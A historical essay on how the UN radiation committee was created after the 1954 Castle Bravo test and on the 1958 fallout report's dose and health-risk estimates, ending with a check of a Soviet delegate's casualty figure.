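# UNSCEAR's 1958 Fallout Report and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

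## Fallout and the creation of a UN radiation committee, 1954 to 1956

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is a body of government-appointed scientists. The UN General Assembly created it in December 1955, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were all testing nuclear weapons in the open air. In August 1958 the committee published the first international assessment of the radioactive material those tests had spread around the world and the harm it might do. On 5 August 1963 the same three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, giving up nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The committee had no mandate to recommend such a treaty or any other policy. The physics of fallout, and the terms on which governments agreed to study it, do much to explain how the committee's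 findings still entered the argument over testing.

### How fallout comes down

A nuclear explosion splits nuclei of uranium or plutonium into lighter fragments called fission products, most of them radioactive. The heat vaporises these along with the rest of the bomb, and as the fireball cools the vapour condenses into particles or onto dust. Fallout is the part of this material that returns to the earth's surface. Where and when it lands depends mostly on how large the particles are and how high the cloud carries them.

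The coarsest particles make up local fallout. A bomb that explodes at ground level sucks up soil or, on a Pacific atoll, pulverised coral. The heavier grains fall back within about a day along a downwind strip that can be hundreds of kilometres long. Many short-lived fission products have not yet decayed by then, so the radiation can be lethal.

Finer material that stays below about 14 km becomes tropospheric fallout. Winds carry it round the globe, roughly along the latitude of the test, and it comes down within months, mostly in rain.

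A large hydrogen bomb throws much of its debris higher still, into the stratosphere, where no rain forms and the particles are too small to sink under their own weight. They descend only as stratospheric air mixes with the air below, where weather brings them to the ground. This stratospheric fallout continues for years and reaches every country, including those that have never tested a nuclear weapon.

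By the time the fallout arrives, the short-lived fission products have largely decayed, and two long-lived ones matter most. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 28 years, so a quarter of it remains after 56. Because it behaves chemically like calcium, it passes from grass into cows' milk and settles in the growing bones of children who drink it, where it irradiates the bone and marrow. Caesium-137, with a half-life of about 30 years, behaves like potassium and spreads through the soft tissues, including the reproductive organs. It also gives off penetrating gamma rays, so caesium on the ground irradiates even people who haven't swallowed any.

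### Doses, and two kinds of harm

Scientists in the 1950s used three units of radiation that have since gone out of use in most countries. The roentgen is a measure of the ionisation that X-rays or gamma rays produce in air. The rad is a measure of the energy that tissue absorbs, and 1 rad equals 0.01 gray in modern units. Some kinds of radiation do more damage than others for the same energy, so the rem adds a weighting:

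dose in rem = dose in rad × relative biological effectiveness

One rem is 0.01 sievert, and a millirem (mrem) is a thousandth of a rem. The weighting factor that converts rads to rems is about one for the beta and gamma radiation of fallout, so the two units are nearly interchangeable here. A roentgen of gamma rays delivers close to 1 rad to soft tissue.

Somatic effects harm the exposed person, through radiation sickness within days or weeks of a large dose or through leukaemia and other cancers years later. Genetic effects harm descendants and arise when radiation causes mutations in the cells that produce eggs and sperm. Two doses are therefore of particular interest, the marrow dose for leukaemia and the gonad dose for inherited harm.

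Much of the later dispute was about whether these harms have a threshold, a dose below which they do not occur. Radiation sickness has one. Geneticists had found none for mutations, whose number in their experiments rose in proportion to the dose. For leukaemia, nobody knew. The answer greatly affects the expected number of deaths when a tiny dose reaches the whole world's population. If, to use an invented figure, 1 rem gives a person a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal disease, and the risk is proportional to the dose, then 1 mrem adds one chance in ten million, which most people would ignore. If each of the 2.8 billion people alive in the mid-1950s received that dose, the expected toll would be 280 deaths. With a threshold above 1 mrem, it would be zero. Scientists who agreed on every measurement of fallout could therefore still disagree, in good faith, about whether the danger was negligible.

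### Castle Bravo and the call for a standstill

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons (15 million tons of TNT), about twice what its designers had expected. The wind carried the debris over inhabited atolls, including Rongelap and Utirik, and over a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The crew developed severe radiation sickness and one of them later died.

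Until then, governments had discussed a halt to testing only as part of much larger schemes for general disarmament or the international control of atomic energy. In the United Nations' *The Partial Test Ban* (1988), William Waldegrave, a British Foreign Office minister, traced the first calls for a separate test ban to the Bravo accident. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, was the first statesman to make one. On 2 April 1954 he told the Indian parliament that he still hoped for complete nuclear disarmament, but that in the meantime the powers should conclude a "standstill agreement" on tests. The US National Security Council dismissed the idea as impractical.

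In July 1954 a petition from the people of the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed as a UN trust territory, came before the UN's Trusteeship Council. In early 1955 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (the American agency that built and tested the weapons), released a report on the effects of large explosions, but it did little to calm the public. That April the Asian and African governments that met at Bandung in Indonesia declared their support for ending the tests.

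### Why Washington proposed a committee

Several parties proposed an international scientific inquiry. Sweden was among the first governments to suggest one. In March 1955 the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the wartime bomb project had helped found, urged the US government to support a UN commission on the hazards of tests. The commission proposed in *FAS Proposes Study* (1955) would have studied the contamination, gathered expert opinion on the biological and genetic effects, and set an agreed danger threshold.

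On 22 June 1955 the United States announced its own proposal that the United Nations pool the world's knowledge of how radiation affects health. In the same month President Eisenhower had approved an interagency review's conclusion that a moratorium on hydrogen bomb tests was against American interests unless it was part of a comprehensive disarmament agreement with safeguards. The timing of these decisions suggests that the committee was meant to answer public anxiety while the tests went on. According to the United Nations' *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955), the American delegate, James Wadsworth, gave the General Assembly a different but compatible reason, that people everywhere needed to understand the hazards of radiation if the world was to enjoy the benefits of peaceful atomic energy.

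American officials also expected the facts to support their position. In the memorandum that put the subject on the Assembly's agenda, they wrote that "properly safeguarded nuclear testing does not constitute a threat to human health".

### What India and the Soviet Union wanted

V. K. Krishna Menon, the Indian delegate, criticized that sentence in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security. The United Nations' *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955) records his speech of 4 November. Other delegates had found it reassuring that people have always lived with natural radiation. Two days earlier, Percy Spender of Australia had listed what a person receives over thirty years, in figures recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 777th Meeting* (1955): about 1.5 roentgens from cosmic rays at sea level, up to 3 from soil and rocks, and 1 from potassium in the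 body. Medical X-rays might add 0.5 in a country with good health services. He thought weapons and reactors together had raised the total only slightly.

Menon replied that natural radiation was irrelevant because human beings were adapted to the existing level and an increase might harm them. He added that no dose of radiation was too small to cause mutations, and that those who called the present level safe could not guarantee that it would stay the same.

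He supported an amendment by Indonesia and Syria on ending nuclear tests, but did not propose an end to testing himself. His own amendments called for more committee members, so that countries without a stake in nuclear weapons would carry more weight, and for the members to evaluate the evidence collectively. He also wanted the committee to accept data from anywhere. The draft allowed information only from states that belonged to the United Nations or its specialized agencies, which in practice shut out the People's Republic of China.

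The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, asked for much more. He wanted the Assembly to take a position on the public demand for an end to test explosions, and he described an agreement to stop them as a step towards prohibiting nuclear weapons. He also proposed seats for China and Romania, and wanted the committee to work on radiation protection and medical treatment.

Kuznetsov also objected to grouping radiation from bombs with radiation from peaceful uses, and compared them to a hurricane and a fan. Pierson Dixon of Britain saw no reason to separate them, since both were ionizing radiation acting on the same human bodies. Dixon was right about the biology, because a rem does the same damage whatever its source. But Kuznetsov was talking about control, since a hospital can switch off an X-ray machine but nobody can call back a radioactive cloud. Dixon's view prevailed, so the committee would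 always present fallout alongside natural and medical radiation, which was bound to make fallout look small by comparison.

The British delegate also resisted collective evaluation. He told the meeting that experience had shown how extraordinarily hard it was to get a consensus even among the geneticists of a single country.

### Resolution 913 (X)

The General Assembly approved the plan as resolution 913 (X) on 3 December 1955, and the United Nations' catalogue entry, *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955), records that it was adopted without a vote. The committee was to receive and compile national reports on radiation levels and biological effects, recommend uniform methods for collecting and measuring samples, and judge how useful each report was. It had to submit progress reports every year and an overall summary by 1 July 1958. The First Committee later described the task, in the United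 Nations' *Effects of Atomic Radiation* (1958), as "collating" information on the effects of radiation on man and his environment.

The resolution did not call for stopping or limiting tests, or request advice on whether to do so. It also omitted the danger threshold that the American scientists had wanted and Kuznetsov's medical tasks, which Dixon had said were already in the hands of the World Health Organization and the International Labour Office. Carlos Romulo of the Philippines had suggested a UN monitoring service to fill gaps in the world's data, but he did not press the idea. The committee therefore had no instruments of its own and had to work with the data governments chose to send. Menon tried again in the full Assembly to allow data from non-members, but the United States and Britain again opposed him, and the restriction stayed. The resolution neither requested nor prohibited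 a joint conclusion by the members about nuclear tests, an omission that proved important.

Membership was where the sponsors gave most ground. They had planned for eleven countries, and Wadsworth argued that a larger committee would be unwieldy. Twenty delegations, led by the Latin Americans, secured four more seats, for Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico. The full list was:

- Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil and Canada
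- Czechoslovakia, Egypt, France, India and Japan
- Mexico, the Soviet Union, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States

The three nuclear powers had seats on the committee, as did India, whose prime minister had first called for a standstill on nuclear testing, and Japan, the home of the Lucky Dragon's crew. Japan was not yet a member of the United Nations, so the Secretary-General had to invite it separately.

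Each government appointed a scientist, with alternates and advisers. A dispute over travel expenses raised the question of how independent these scientists were supposed to be. The Assembly's budget committee had voted to pay the members' costs, estimated at $43,000, out of UN funds. Wadsworth objected that this might create the impression that they served in a personal capacity, when in the American view the committee was "a governmental body", according to the UN record of the plenary. The United States then sent Shields Warren, an eminent specialist and former director of the biology and medicine division of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency whose tests were at issue.

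The committee held its first full session from 14 to 23 March 1956, according to *UNSCEAR*, a short history from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### The national reports of June 1956

Before the committee had produced anything of substance, the US National Academy of Sciences published *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation* and, in the same month, Britain's Medical Research Council published *The Hazards to Man of Nuclear and Allied Radiations*.

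The academy's geneticists accepted that any dose to the gonads, however small, does some genetic harm. They estimated that if testing continued at the rate of the previous five years, fallout would give the average American about 0.1 roentgen over thirty years, but warned that the true figure could be five times higher or lower. They put the dose from medical X-rays at about 3 roentgens over the same period, six times Spender's figure, which shows how rough such estimates still were. They concluded that tests at the current rate posed no immediate danger, and they gave more attention to medical X-rays and the coming atomic power industry.

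The British scientists reached similar numbers. They put the gonad dose from fallout at about 1 per cent of natural background, compared with 22 per cent for diagnostic X-rays. They were more concerned about strontium-90. They calculated that past tests alone might leave at most 0.045 curie of it per square mile by 1965 (a curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second), and compared this with roughly 1 curie of natural radium in the top foot of the same soil. Menon's objection applies to that comparison as much as to Spender's. The council expected no detectable harm at existing levels, but warned that if testing accelerated, especially with more hydrogen bombs, strontium in bone could approach levels that would injure a small number of people within the lifetime of some then living.

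Both assessments were reassuring only if testing did not accelerate, which was for governments to decide. American officials saw the connection at once. At a meeting of the President's Special Committee on Disarmament Problems on 15 June, Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, asked for an analysis of the two reports, and the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) replied on 12 July.

The reports did not settle the scientific argument either. In September 1957, after two weeks of congressional hearings on fallout, a panel of American scientists wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* that even specialists still seemed to disagree about the size of the hazard.

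## What the 1958 report said about fallout and radiation doses

The committee sent its first comprehensive report to the UN Secretary-General on 13 June 1958, and he distributed it on 10 August, according to the United Nations. The report gave the members' agreed estimates of how much radiation people receive from fallout. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee, an intergovernmental body, later reprinted many of the relevant passages in a study of whether nuclear tests were legal.

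The calculations are easiest to follow in the United Nations' *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958). The UN secretariat wrote it with a group of the committee's experts and finished it just before the committee met in June. The committee members had no time to study it, so they released it without adopting it. Its method and some of its results differ somewhat from the report's.

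### From the stratosphere to the ground

The working paper lists sixteen steps between strontium-90 entering the stratosphere in a bomb's debris and an average dose to the bone marrow. Several of these are assumptions that nobody could yet check.

The experts assumed that about a tenth of the strontium-90 in the stratosphere came down each year, although other scientists' values ranged from 7 to 20 per cent. For the end of 1958, they estimated a worldwide average of 5 millicuries (thousandths of a curie) of strontium-90 per square kilometre on the ground and 15 still in the stratosphere, so about three-quarters of it had yet to land.

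Fallout landed unevenly. Countries between 30 and 50 degrees north, a band that includes most of the United States, southern Europe, northern China and Japan, received about three times the world average of long-lived isotopes. The committee attributed this to the weather and to the concentration of tests in the northern hemisphere. Deposits were smaller in the tropics and the southern hemisphere, although between 30 and 50 degrees south they came close to the world average. Because most people live in the north, the committee estimated that the average person lived on ground with twice the average deposit, or about 10 millicuries per square kilometre.

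That figure would keep rising even if the tests stopped. For a halt at the end of 1958, the working paper's equations give a peak of about 23 millicuries per square kilometre some 13 years later, when radioactive decay begins to exceed new fallout.

### How strontium gets into bone

Strontium-90 reaches plants by settling on their leaves and by entering the soil, where roots take it up along with calcium. It then follows calcium through food into bone, so the important quantity is the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium in the diet. A food rich in both can put less strontium-90 into bone than one poor in calcium.

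The experts expressed this ratio in micromicrocuries (millionths of a millionth of a curie) of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. From measurements of milk in Britain and at Perry, New York, they estimated that each millicurie per square kilometre on the ground adds 0.15 of these units to the new bone of people who get their calcium from milk. Measurements of Japanese rice gave 0.9. One unit in the bone gives the marrow about 0.6 mrem a year. For the 10 millicuries per square kilometre around the average person at the end of 1958, new bone would therefore irradiate the marrow at these rates:

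- on a milk diet, 10 × 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.9 mrem a year
- on a rice diet, 10 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 5.4 mrem a year

The committee attributed the gap to diet and soil rather than to heavier fallout in Japan. In mid-1957 the ground in Japan and in Britain held about the same amount of strontium-90, some 8 millicuries per square kilometre. The Japanese drank little milk and got most of their calcium from rice and other plant foods, and many of their fields were low in calcium, so crops took up proportionally more strontium. Cows pass calcium into their milk more readily than strontium, so milk contains less strontium relative to calcium than their feed does. The committee also found smaller differences in the ratio of strontium to calcium elsewhere in the diet. The ratio was higher in brown rice than in white, higher in rainwater than in river water, and higher in freshwater fish than in sea fish.

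Strontium-90 concentrations in bone also depended on age, because an adult in 1958 had formed most of his skeleton before there was any strontium-90 in food, while a small child was still building one from contaminated calcium. The highest concentrations were in children between a few months and five years old, and UNSCEAR based its estimates of marrow doses on the concentrations it expected in young children. The difference between children and adults was already a political argument. In an earlier debate in the United Nations First Committee, a delegate cited Columbia University research to claim that small children had three to four times as much strontium in their bodies as adults.

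Strontium from fallout can also enter the bones of a foetus from the second trimester, when they begin to harden. In 1958 strontium added less than 1 per cent to the radiation those bones received from natural sources, but the committee expected this to reach about 10 per cent eventually if tests continued at the same rate.

The dose varies even within one skeleton, because the radiation from strontium travels only a short distance. Bone cells would receive on average about three times as much as the marrow. Marrow cells almost enclosed by bone would receive about as much as the bone, and the committee thought the highest marrow dose might be five times the average.

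### The doses from past tests

The committee's main estimates cover stratospheric fallout from weapons that had already exploded. Each estimate is an average over a large population and applies to a particular organ over a particular number of years.

The committee estimated the gonad dose from fallout at 10 mrem over 30 years, most of it from caesium-137. The estimate covers 30 years because that is roughly the age at which people have children, and damage to the reproductive cells after that is not passed on.

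Scientists could measure the caesium inside the body, which gave the gonads about 1 mrem a year in Britain and the United States in 1956 and 1957. The dose from caesium on the ground was much harder to estimate, because walls, uneven ground and weathering all weaken the gamma rays. The working paper divided the unshielded dose by 10 to account for this. Other scientists had suggested dividing by anything from 3 to 21, and the paper warned that the true uncertainty might be even wider. Its 30-year result for people born in the 1950s, the most exposed generation, was 15 mrem, 50% more than the report's figure.

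The period for the bone marrow is 70 years, a whole lifetime, because nobody could show that a shorter period was right for leukaemia. The committee estimated 160 mrem for people who get most of their calcium from milk and 960 mrem for people who get most of it from rice. The working paper's estimates are only 83 and 500 mrem. Part of the difference probably comes from how each calculation treats the skeleton. The committee assumed that all the calcium in the body contained as much strontium as the current diet would give it. The experts called this "obviously an overestimate", though not a serious one for the young, and assumed instead that the skeleton exchanges its calcium slowly, half of it in 50 years.

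Both calculations give rice eaters six times the dose of milk drinkers. In the State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, the American mission to the UN listed this difference first among the findings it thought might cause a public reaction, but gave the ratio as five.

Tropospheric fallout contributes a separate dose, mostly from isotopes that decay within days or months. The committee estimated that material on the ground gave the gonads and bone marrow about 0.5 mrem a year each. Material that people ate or inhaled added about 0.2 mrem a year to the marrow and almost nothing to the gonads. Storing food reduces this internal dose because much of the radioactivity decays before anyone eats it. All of the dose from tropospheric fallout would fade within months of the last test.

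Some doses were much higher than the yearly average. In limited areas, radiation from tropospheric fallout rose to about the natural level for a few days after a test. Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, gave thyroids in the United States about 5 mrem a year in 1955 and 1956, even away from the test sites. The working paper also traced strontium-89, which has a half-life of 51 days, through milk. Infants whose bones began to harden just as the seasonal contamination arrived would receive about 10 mrem to the marrow in their first year, roughly a hundred times the population average.

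### Fallout compared with natural radiation

The working paper's estimates of harm from natural radiation imply a dose of about 0.1 rem a year. That comes to 3 rem in 30 years and 7 rem in 70, or 3,000 and 7,000 mrem. Set against these, the committee's figures for stratospheric fallout from past tests are:

- gonads: 10 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.3 per cent of the natural dose
- marrow, milk diet: 160 ÷ 7,000, or about 2 per cent
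- marrow, rice diet: 960 ÷ 7,000, or about 14 per cent

The natural dose is uncertain. The list Percy Spender gave the First Committee in 1955 added up to as much as 5.5 roentgens over thirty years. Using that figure would nearly halve the first percentage.

A full account would also have to include tropospheric fallout. At 0.5 mrem a year, it would give the gonads 15 mrem over 30 years of continued testing, more than all the stratospheric fallout from past tests. The two doses together would still be less than 1 per cent of the natural dose.

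Britain had argued in 1955 for counting radiation from all sources together. The result for the gonads was as reassuring as the testing powers could have hoped, but the result for bone marrow was less so. Fallout would add 14 per cent to the lifetime marrow dose of people in Asia, which is not trivial, and few of their governments had any say in the tests.

### If the tests stopped or went on

The working paper notes that future testing cannot be predicted scientifically, but the committee thought it useful to estimate the effects of continued testing in two cases. In the first, the bombs add just enough strontium to the stratosphere each year to keep fallout at its 1958 rate. In the second, testing continues at its average 1954–1958 pace, which adds more than twice as much strontium each year as the first case, so strontium builds up in the stratosphere and fallout increases.

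The table below gives the United Nations working paper's results in mrem. Where there are two numbers, the lower is for a constant rate of fallout and the higher is for a constant rate of testing. The gonad doses include tropospheric fallout, while the marrow doses are for strontium-90 from the stratosphere alone. All the doses are for the generation that would receive the most.

| Tests end | Gonads, 30 years | Marrow, 70 years, milk diet | Marrow, 70 years, rice diet |
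|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1958 | 18 | 83 | 500 |
| End of 1968 | 35 to 50 | 150 to 235 | 900 to 1,420 |
| End of 1978 | 49 to 79 | 205 to 375 | 1,250 to 2,250 |
| End of 1988 | 57 to 97 | 255 to 495 | 1,550 to 3,000 |
| Never | 78 to 158 | 500 to 1,130 | 3,000 to 6,760 |
| Natural radiation, for comparison | 3,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |

The marrow doses in the first row are about half the committee's own estimates for the same fallout, so the later rows are a better guide to how fast the doses grow than to their exact size. Another ten years of testing at the average pace would nearly triple the marrow dose on either diet. If testing never stopped, the marrow dose from fallout for rice eaters would eventually be almost as large as the natural dose, although this would take more than a century. The gonad dose would reach only about 5 per cent of the natural dose in the worst case.

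Doses calculated over 30 or 70 years leave out any radiation received later, so the experts also calculated a "dose commitment", the total dose that a year of testing would deliver to the average person over all future time. At the average rate of testing from 1954 to 1958, each further year of tests added a dose commitment of 5.3 mrem to the gonads and, to the marrow, 12 mrem on a milk diet or 73 mrem on a rice diet. Much of this dose would reach people long after the explosions, even if testing had stopped by then.

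Past tests had already committed the gonads to 27 mrem by this measure, not counting carbon-14. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into this isotope, which has a half-life of about 5,600 years and enters all living things. The extra dose would be only 0.005 to 0.01 mrem a year, but the full commitment equals that rate sustained for 8,000 years, or 40 to 80 mrem. Over all time, carbon-14 might therefore deliver a larger dose than the caesium. The experts reported the carbon-14 dose separately because they did not know how to weigh a dose spread over thousands of years against one that people would receive within a lifetime.

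### What the committee could not measure

The committee warned that its information was inadequate for an accurate evaluation of every hazard and that many of its estimates were approximate or tentative. Measured deposits on the ground were among the firmer parts of the calculation. In a much later annex, UNSCEAR still judged its own global dose estimates based on strontium-90 deposition to be accurate, particularly for the long-lived isotopes, but those estimates drew on many more years of measurements than were available in 1958.

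The report's worst gap was in the doses close to the test sites. These depend on the design of the weapon, the height of the explosion, the distance, the winds, and whether rain falls through the cloud in the first few hours. The committee concluded that in general nobody could yet calculate them. It mentioned the high exposures of the Marshall Islanders and the Lucky Dragon's crew, but it could not say how often such accidents might happen or how large the doses might be. The worldwide averages therefore leave out the people most heavily exposed to fallout.

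Information was also limited for populated areas farther away, where tropospheric fallout comes down in patches. The committee said it did not have enough data on local variations and temporary increases to judge their biological significance. The working paper's worldwide average of 0.5 mrem a year for the gonads was an assumption based on scattered measurements, because even the distribution of tropospheric fallout at that time was unknown.

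Few countries had measured strontium in food. The marrow estimate for milk drinkers was based on observations in the United States and Britain, and the estimate for rice eaters was based on data from Japan. The committee described the two as the range of "known" dietary contamination, and it asked for further study of where calcium-poor soils lie and how people farm them. Most of the world's rice eaters lived outside Japan, and their soils and diets might have led to higher or lower doses. A poor population living on crops from soil with even less calcium could have received more than the estimated 960 mrem.

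Another of the committee's assumptions probably pushed its estimates the other way. In forecasting strontium levels in bone, it assumed that rain would wash no strontium-90 out of the soil and that only radioactive decay would remove it. The committee acknowledged that this might make its values too high. Any such error would affect both diets, and it would matter most in the forecasts for decades of further testing, because strontium would have the longest time to build up in the soil.

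## What the 1958 report said about harm to health

To estimate the harm from a dose, the committee needed to know how much disease each rem causes. Nobody had measured this for doses as small as those from fallout. Scientists had seen mutations in animals and leukaemia in people after doses hundreds or thousands of times larger, and the committee had to judge what those observations implied for fallout.

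### Mutations and the doubling dose

On inherited harm, the committee agreed with Menon, who had told the First Committee in 1955 that no dose is too small to cause mutations. The N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, printed in a newspaper the day after the report came out, quoted the report's conclusion that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to do genetic harm, and perhaps somatic harm too. Tissue can repair some kinds of damage, so a dose received slowly may do much less harm than the same dose received all at once. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee (now AALCO) made an exception for gene mutations in its material on nuclear tests. If they never heal, only the total dose matters, and a millirem a year for 30 years does as much harm as 30 millirem in an afternoon.

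The committee therefore assumed that mutations rise in proportion to the dose. It put the doubling dose, the amount of radiation per generation that would double the natural mutation rate, at between 10 and 100 rad. About 4 per cent of babies have a hereditary disorder or will develop one. Some of these disorders persist in a population for reasons other than new mutations, so the committee assumed that between a quarter and all of the cases were of kinds that would become more common as the mutation rate rose. Those cases amount to 10,000 to 40,000 in every million births.

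As an illustration, suppose that every generation received a gonad dose of 10 mrem, the committee's 30-year estimate for past tests. (Past tests would not in fact deliver that dose to every generation.) Counting a rad as a rem, the two ends of the range are:

- with a doubling dose of 100 rem, the mutation rate rises by 0.01 per cent, and 0.01 per cent of 10,000 is 1 more affected birth per million
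- with a doubling dose of 10 rem, the mutation rate rises by 0.1 per cent, and 0.1 per cent of 40,000 is 40 more affected births per million

These increases would reach their full size only after many generations. Each generation inherits most of its parents' mutations and adds its own, so the number grows until harmful mutations die out as fast as new ones appear. In the first generation, the increase might be only a tenth of its final size.

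The fortyfold range comes from a factor of ten in the doubling dose and a factor of four in the share of births. The doubling dose was hard to narrow because the evidence came from animals, and nobody knew how the sensitivity of human genes compared. *Background Material for the Development of Radiation Protection Standards* (1960), a staff report of the Federal Radiation Council, which advised the US president, says that the number of mutations a roentgen of X-rays causes in an average gene differed by a factor of 15 between fruit flies and mice. Even within the mouse, the most sensitive gene might mutate 30 times as readily as the least sensitive.

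### Leukaemia and the threshold

Human evidence on leukaemia, including studies of survivors of the Hiroshima bombing, did not settle whether small doses cause the disease at all. The United Nations working paper on fallout, document A/3858, therefore did the calculation under two alternative assumptions. It used these because they gave extreme results, and did not claim that either was more likely than anything in between.

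On one assumption there is no threshold, and the number of cases is proportional to the dose. The experts estimated that 1 rem to all the active bone marrow of a million people would cause 1.5 cases of leukaemia a year for 15 years:

1.5 × 15 = 22.5 cases per million people per rem

They stopped at 15 years because the survivors' extra risk seemed to decline after about ten. If the extra risk lasted for life, the figure would be 52 cases, or 2.3 times as many. They also assumed that how fast the dose arrived made no difference, so they allowed for no recovery between exposures. This was a large assumption, because a bomb delivers its radiation in moments, while strontium in bone delivers it over decades.

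The other assumption is that a threshold exists, which, based on the available data, could lie anywhere from 0 to 400 rem. In that case the average dose matters much less than the highest one, because only people above the threshold can fall ill. The threshold applies to a person's total dose from all sources, so a small dose from fallout could do harm only if natural and medical radiation had already brought that person close to it.

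The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how close people might come to a threshold dose for leukaemia. Someone on a rice diet would get at most about 0.5 rem to the marrow over 70 years if tests stopped in 1958. The experts thought the most exposed parts of the marrow might receive ten times the average, or 5 rem, and the heavier fallout between 30 and 50 degrees north raises that to about 7.5 rem. Adding 7 rem of natural radiation brings the total to about 15 rem. If tests continued indefinitely at their average pace, the total would be a little over 100 rem. Leaving aside medical X-rays and people near the test sites, a threshold of 400 rem would mean that fallout caused no leukaemia in either case. With a threshold of 50 rem, fallout would cause none if the tests stopped, but could cause some if they continued indefinitely.

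### From individual risk to world totals

The experts next multiplied the risk per rem by the dose and by the number of people. They used a world population of 3 billion for leukaemia, and 5 billion for genetic harm because most of the affected children would be born in the future.

The genetic calculation needed one more step, to leave out doses to people who have finished having children. The experts imagined a population in which everyone has children at 30 and dies at 70, so that three-sevenths of the total dose matters:

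genetic cases = 3/7 × (share of births affected ÷ doubling dose) × population × dose

With the committee's ranges, this gives 43 to 1,710 cases per million people per rem. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the estimate for leukaemia.

The table gives worldwide totals over all future years, assuming no threshold. The experts calculated the columns for natural radiation and for a further year of tests, and noted that the figures for a further year also applied to each year from 1954 to 1958. Multiplying those figures by five gives the column for the case in which tests stop.

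| Possible cases worldwide | One year of natural radiation | Tests from 1954 to 1958, then none | Each further year of tests at the average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, if everyone has a milk diet | 6,800 | 4,100 | 820 |
| Leukaemia, if everyone has a rice diet | 6,800 | 24,600 | 4,920 |
| Major genetic effects, lowest estimate | 21,500 | 5,700 | 1,140 |
| Major genetic effects, highest estimate | 860,000 | 228,000 | 45,600 |

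If governments tested only enough to keep fallout at its 1958 rate, each further year of testing would cause less than half as much harm, with 365 cases of leukaemia if people ate a milk diet or 2,190 if they ate a rice diet.

The genetic figures omit carbon-14. Counting its dose equally with the rest of the dose would multiply the number of genetic cases from past tests by 2.5 to 4, if the population stayed constant for thousands of years.

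Nobody could rule out these numbers, but the experts warned that none was the expected result, "not even the likely one", because they could not say how probable their assumptions were. The committee's own report estimated cases per year instead of such totals. The experts thought the yearly estimates gave a result "not far" from theirs.

The danger can look very small or very large, depending on whether it is given as one person's risk or as a worldwide total. On a rice diet, a further year of tests adds 0.073 rem to each person's marrow dose. At 22.5 cases per million per rem, that is 1.6 cases of leukaemia per million people, a risk few would notice among the others in their lives. Across 3 billion people, it is about 4,900 cases. The committee's own estimate of the lifetime dose to rice eaters from tests up to 1958 was 960 mrem, which by this method gives each person only about a 1 in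 46,000 chance of leukaemia. For milk drinkers, the chance is about 1 in 280,000.

American scientists had run into this problem in 1957, when the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published a panel's report on fallout. The panel found little disagreement about the measured doses but thought people could legitimately draw apparently conflicting conclusions from them. It called both "negligible" and "alarming" oversimplifications. It thought fallout deserved moderate weight in a decision about testing, but that the decision had to rest mainly on other grounds. A government could call the tests safe if it cared chiefly about the risk to each of its citizens, but not if it counted the victims.

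### Harm that nobody could see

Nobody could check the estimates by counting patients because, as the Federal Radiation Council pointed out, the delayed illnesses that radiation causes also have other causes. A doctor can't tell a leukaemia caused by fallout from any other.

The increase would also be small compared with the ordinary number of cases. In the working paper's model population of 5 billion, about 71 million children are born each year, and 4 per cent of them, or 2.9 million, have a hereditary disorder. If tests continued indefinitely, they would eventually add 45,600 cases a year by the highest estimate, an increase of 1.6 per cent. The lowest estimate is an increase of 0.16 per cent, on a smaller number of ordinary cases. Few countries kept records good enough to show a change of that size.

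In passages quoted by the N.Z. Press Association, the committee warned that a slow rise in environmental radioactivity might do appreciable damage to large populations before anyone could identify the cause. It asked mankind to be very cautious in case the estimates were too low, but admitted that they might also be too high. The advice holds either way, because if the harm is delayed and hard to attribute, waiting for proof means accepting any further exposure in the meantime.

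American diplomats expected the public to notice other effects too. In the telegram about a draft of the report, the US mission to the UN told the State Department that the committee thought children, foetuses and embryos were probably particularly susceptible to radiation, especially to the leukaemia and bone tumours it could cause. According to the draft, more radiation might also lower intelligence and shorten lives. The working paper has no estimates for bone tumours, lower intelligence or shorter lives.

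The draft did have estimates for bone tumours. According to the telegram, it gave these ranges for continued testing, under the most disadvantageous assumptions in the report:

- 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukaemia a year
- 6,000 to 170,000 bone tumours a year
- 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects a year

The mission described the figures as tentative. The top of the leukaemia range is six times the working paper's highest estimate. Part of the gap probably comes from the committee's marrow doses, which were about twice those in the working paper. A risk that lasted for life instead of 15 years would explain more of it. The experts called two such sets of results "not far" apart by the standards of their field, where a factor of ten was normal.

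### The Soviet figure of 3,750,000 cases

In the UN debate on the report in December 1958, the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, gave a single number instead of these ranges. The United Nations' *First Committee 1011th Meeting* (1958) records his claim that, based on UNSCEAR's findings, continued testing at the present rate could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within one generation.

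Zorin's number works out to 125,000 cases a year over a generation of 30 years. The ranges in the draft add up to between 9,000 and 320,000 cases a year, or between 270,000 and 9.6 million over 30 years. His number is about two-fifths of the maximum and 14 times the minimum. He could have reached it from the draft's figures, although the committee could still have changed them before publication.

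The working paper supports him less. Its highest estimates for leukaemia and genetic harm total about 50,500 cases for each year of tests, or 1.5 million for 30 years. Its lowest estimates total about 59,000 for the same 30 years. The working paper leaves out bone cancer, which could in principle make up the difference.

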